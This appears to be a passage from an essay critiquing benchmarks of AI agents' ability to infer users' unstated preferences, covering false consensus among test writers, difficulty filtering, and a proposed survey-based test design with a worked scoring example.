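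A benchmark writer can therefore make the same mistake as the man in the kitchen, who might write a test about the toaster, mark a bare worktop as correct, and conclude that most agents lack common sense. This is an inference from research on students and survey respondents, since the four papers don't report how common their writers thought the expectations were. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their scenarios reflect their own perspectives and may not represent users of other cultures, ages and technical backgrounds.

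Requiring three people to agree on an expectation filters out some of those that many users don't share, but not all. Suppose a writer proposes 100 of their own expectations. 95% of people share the first 50, but only half share the other 50. Two randomly chosen reviewers each approve the expectations they share. On average, both will approve about 45 of the first group (50 × 0.95²) and 12.5 of the second (50 × 0.5²), so more than a fifth of the approved expectations are ones that half of users don't share. If the reviewers resemble the writer, the proportion will probably be higher.

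### Keeping only what some model gets wrong

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected for difficulty. Whenever an agent passed a draft scenario, the drafting model changed the scenario to make the agent fail, and repeated this until the agent failed or the attempts ran out. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one other scored 100%.

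Such a filter is useful for comparing models, because a scenario that every model passes reveals no difference between them. But it lowers the scores. Suppose every leading model handles 800 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly, and the best model also handles half of the other 200. That model succeeds on 90% of ordinary requests but would score 50% on a benchmark made up of only the 200 hard ones. For the same reason, the 48.3% in the actual test is not an estimate of how often an agent would satisfy somebody using a phone.

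The filter can also increase the share of disputed expectations, which an agent can fail by doing what half of all users want. The reviewers approved roughly 45 widely held expectations and 12.5 disputed ones. Suppose all the leading models meet 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. Removing the expectations they all meet leaves 9 widely held and 7.5 disputed, so the disputed share rises from 22% to 45%. These figures are invented, but the disputed share would plausibly rise whenever models are better at meeting expectations that most people share.

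A milder form of the same selection affects the 41.1% reported by Yang and colleagues. They obtained 25 of their 60 requirements by having GPT-4o look for things missing from smaller models' answers. The tested models reliably met 21.5% of these requirements without being told, compared with 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts. Without those 25 requirements, the overall figure would have been about 55%.

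### A test based on users' own answers

A better test would find out what users want, and what they think others want, before anyone decides what an agent should have known. For household help, it could work like this:

1. Recruit 500 people from one named population, such as adults in one country who share a home. Each writes a real instruction for tidying their own kitchen before seeing any list of possible requirements.
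2. Show everyone the same points that such an instruction might leave open, with pictures of the possible results. They choose the result they want and say how much the wrong one would bother them.
3. Ask what percentage of that population would make the same choice.
4. Give the instructions to agents in simulated kitchens. If an agent asks a question, it gets the answer that the writer of that instruction gave.

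The researchers can then sort the points into shared and personal. A point counts as shared if it is common sense in that population, with "nearly everyone" set at 95% or more. All other points count as personal, including results that most people want without realising that others do. With 500 people, a measured 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Shared and personal points need separate scores. On shared points, the agent should do what people expect without asking. On personal points, it should satisfy the person who wrote the instruction, whether by inspecting the kitchen, asking, or showing its work. Wrong results and questions both lower its score in proportion to the trouble they cause.

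An invented example shows why one overall pass rate isn't enough. An instruction leaves ten points open. On eight of them, 97% of people want the same thing. The other two are personal, and people split 60 to 40 on each. As in the earlier toaster example, a wrong result counts as 10 units of trouble for the user and a question counts as 1. The test's writer is in the majority on the eight shared points and in the minority on both personal ones.

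| What the agent does | Shared points right | Personal points right | Questions | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the majority and never asks | 97% | 60% | 0 | 10.4 |
| Asks about everything | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10.0 |
| Asks only about the personal points | 97% | 100% | 2 | 4.4 |
| Does what the test's writer would want | 97% | 40% | 0 | 14.4 |

The third agent serves users best. But if the writer had used their own preferences as the answer key, the last agent would have scored 100%, even though it causes users the most trouble.

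The researchers should keep several features of the existing tests. They should run every task a second time with all the user's preferences spelled out, much as Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did, so that poor execution isn't counted as a failure to infer them. They should leave clues in only some kitchens, to distinguish agents that look around from agents that guess well. They should also keep the points that every model gets right, and report the difficult ones separately.

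The pictures may create some preferences, so the researchers should ask some participants again two weeks later and leave any preferences that change out of the score. Real users may also answer an agent's questions less clearly than a simulation that uses a questionnaire, so at least part of the test should use the participants themselves.

The data would also show how many omissions could be due to false consensus. For each personal preference that somebody left out, the researchers would know whether that person thought nearly everyone shared it. If most people who left out a minority preference knew it was unusual, false consensus couldn't be the main reason agents miss unstated preferences.

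Finally, the test's designers should answer the same questions before they see the survey results. Comparing their answers with the results will show whether they overestimate how many people share their expectations, and which of their "obvious" requirements to move to the personal list.
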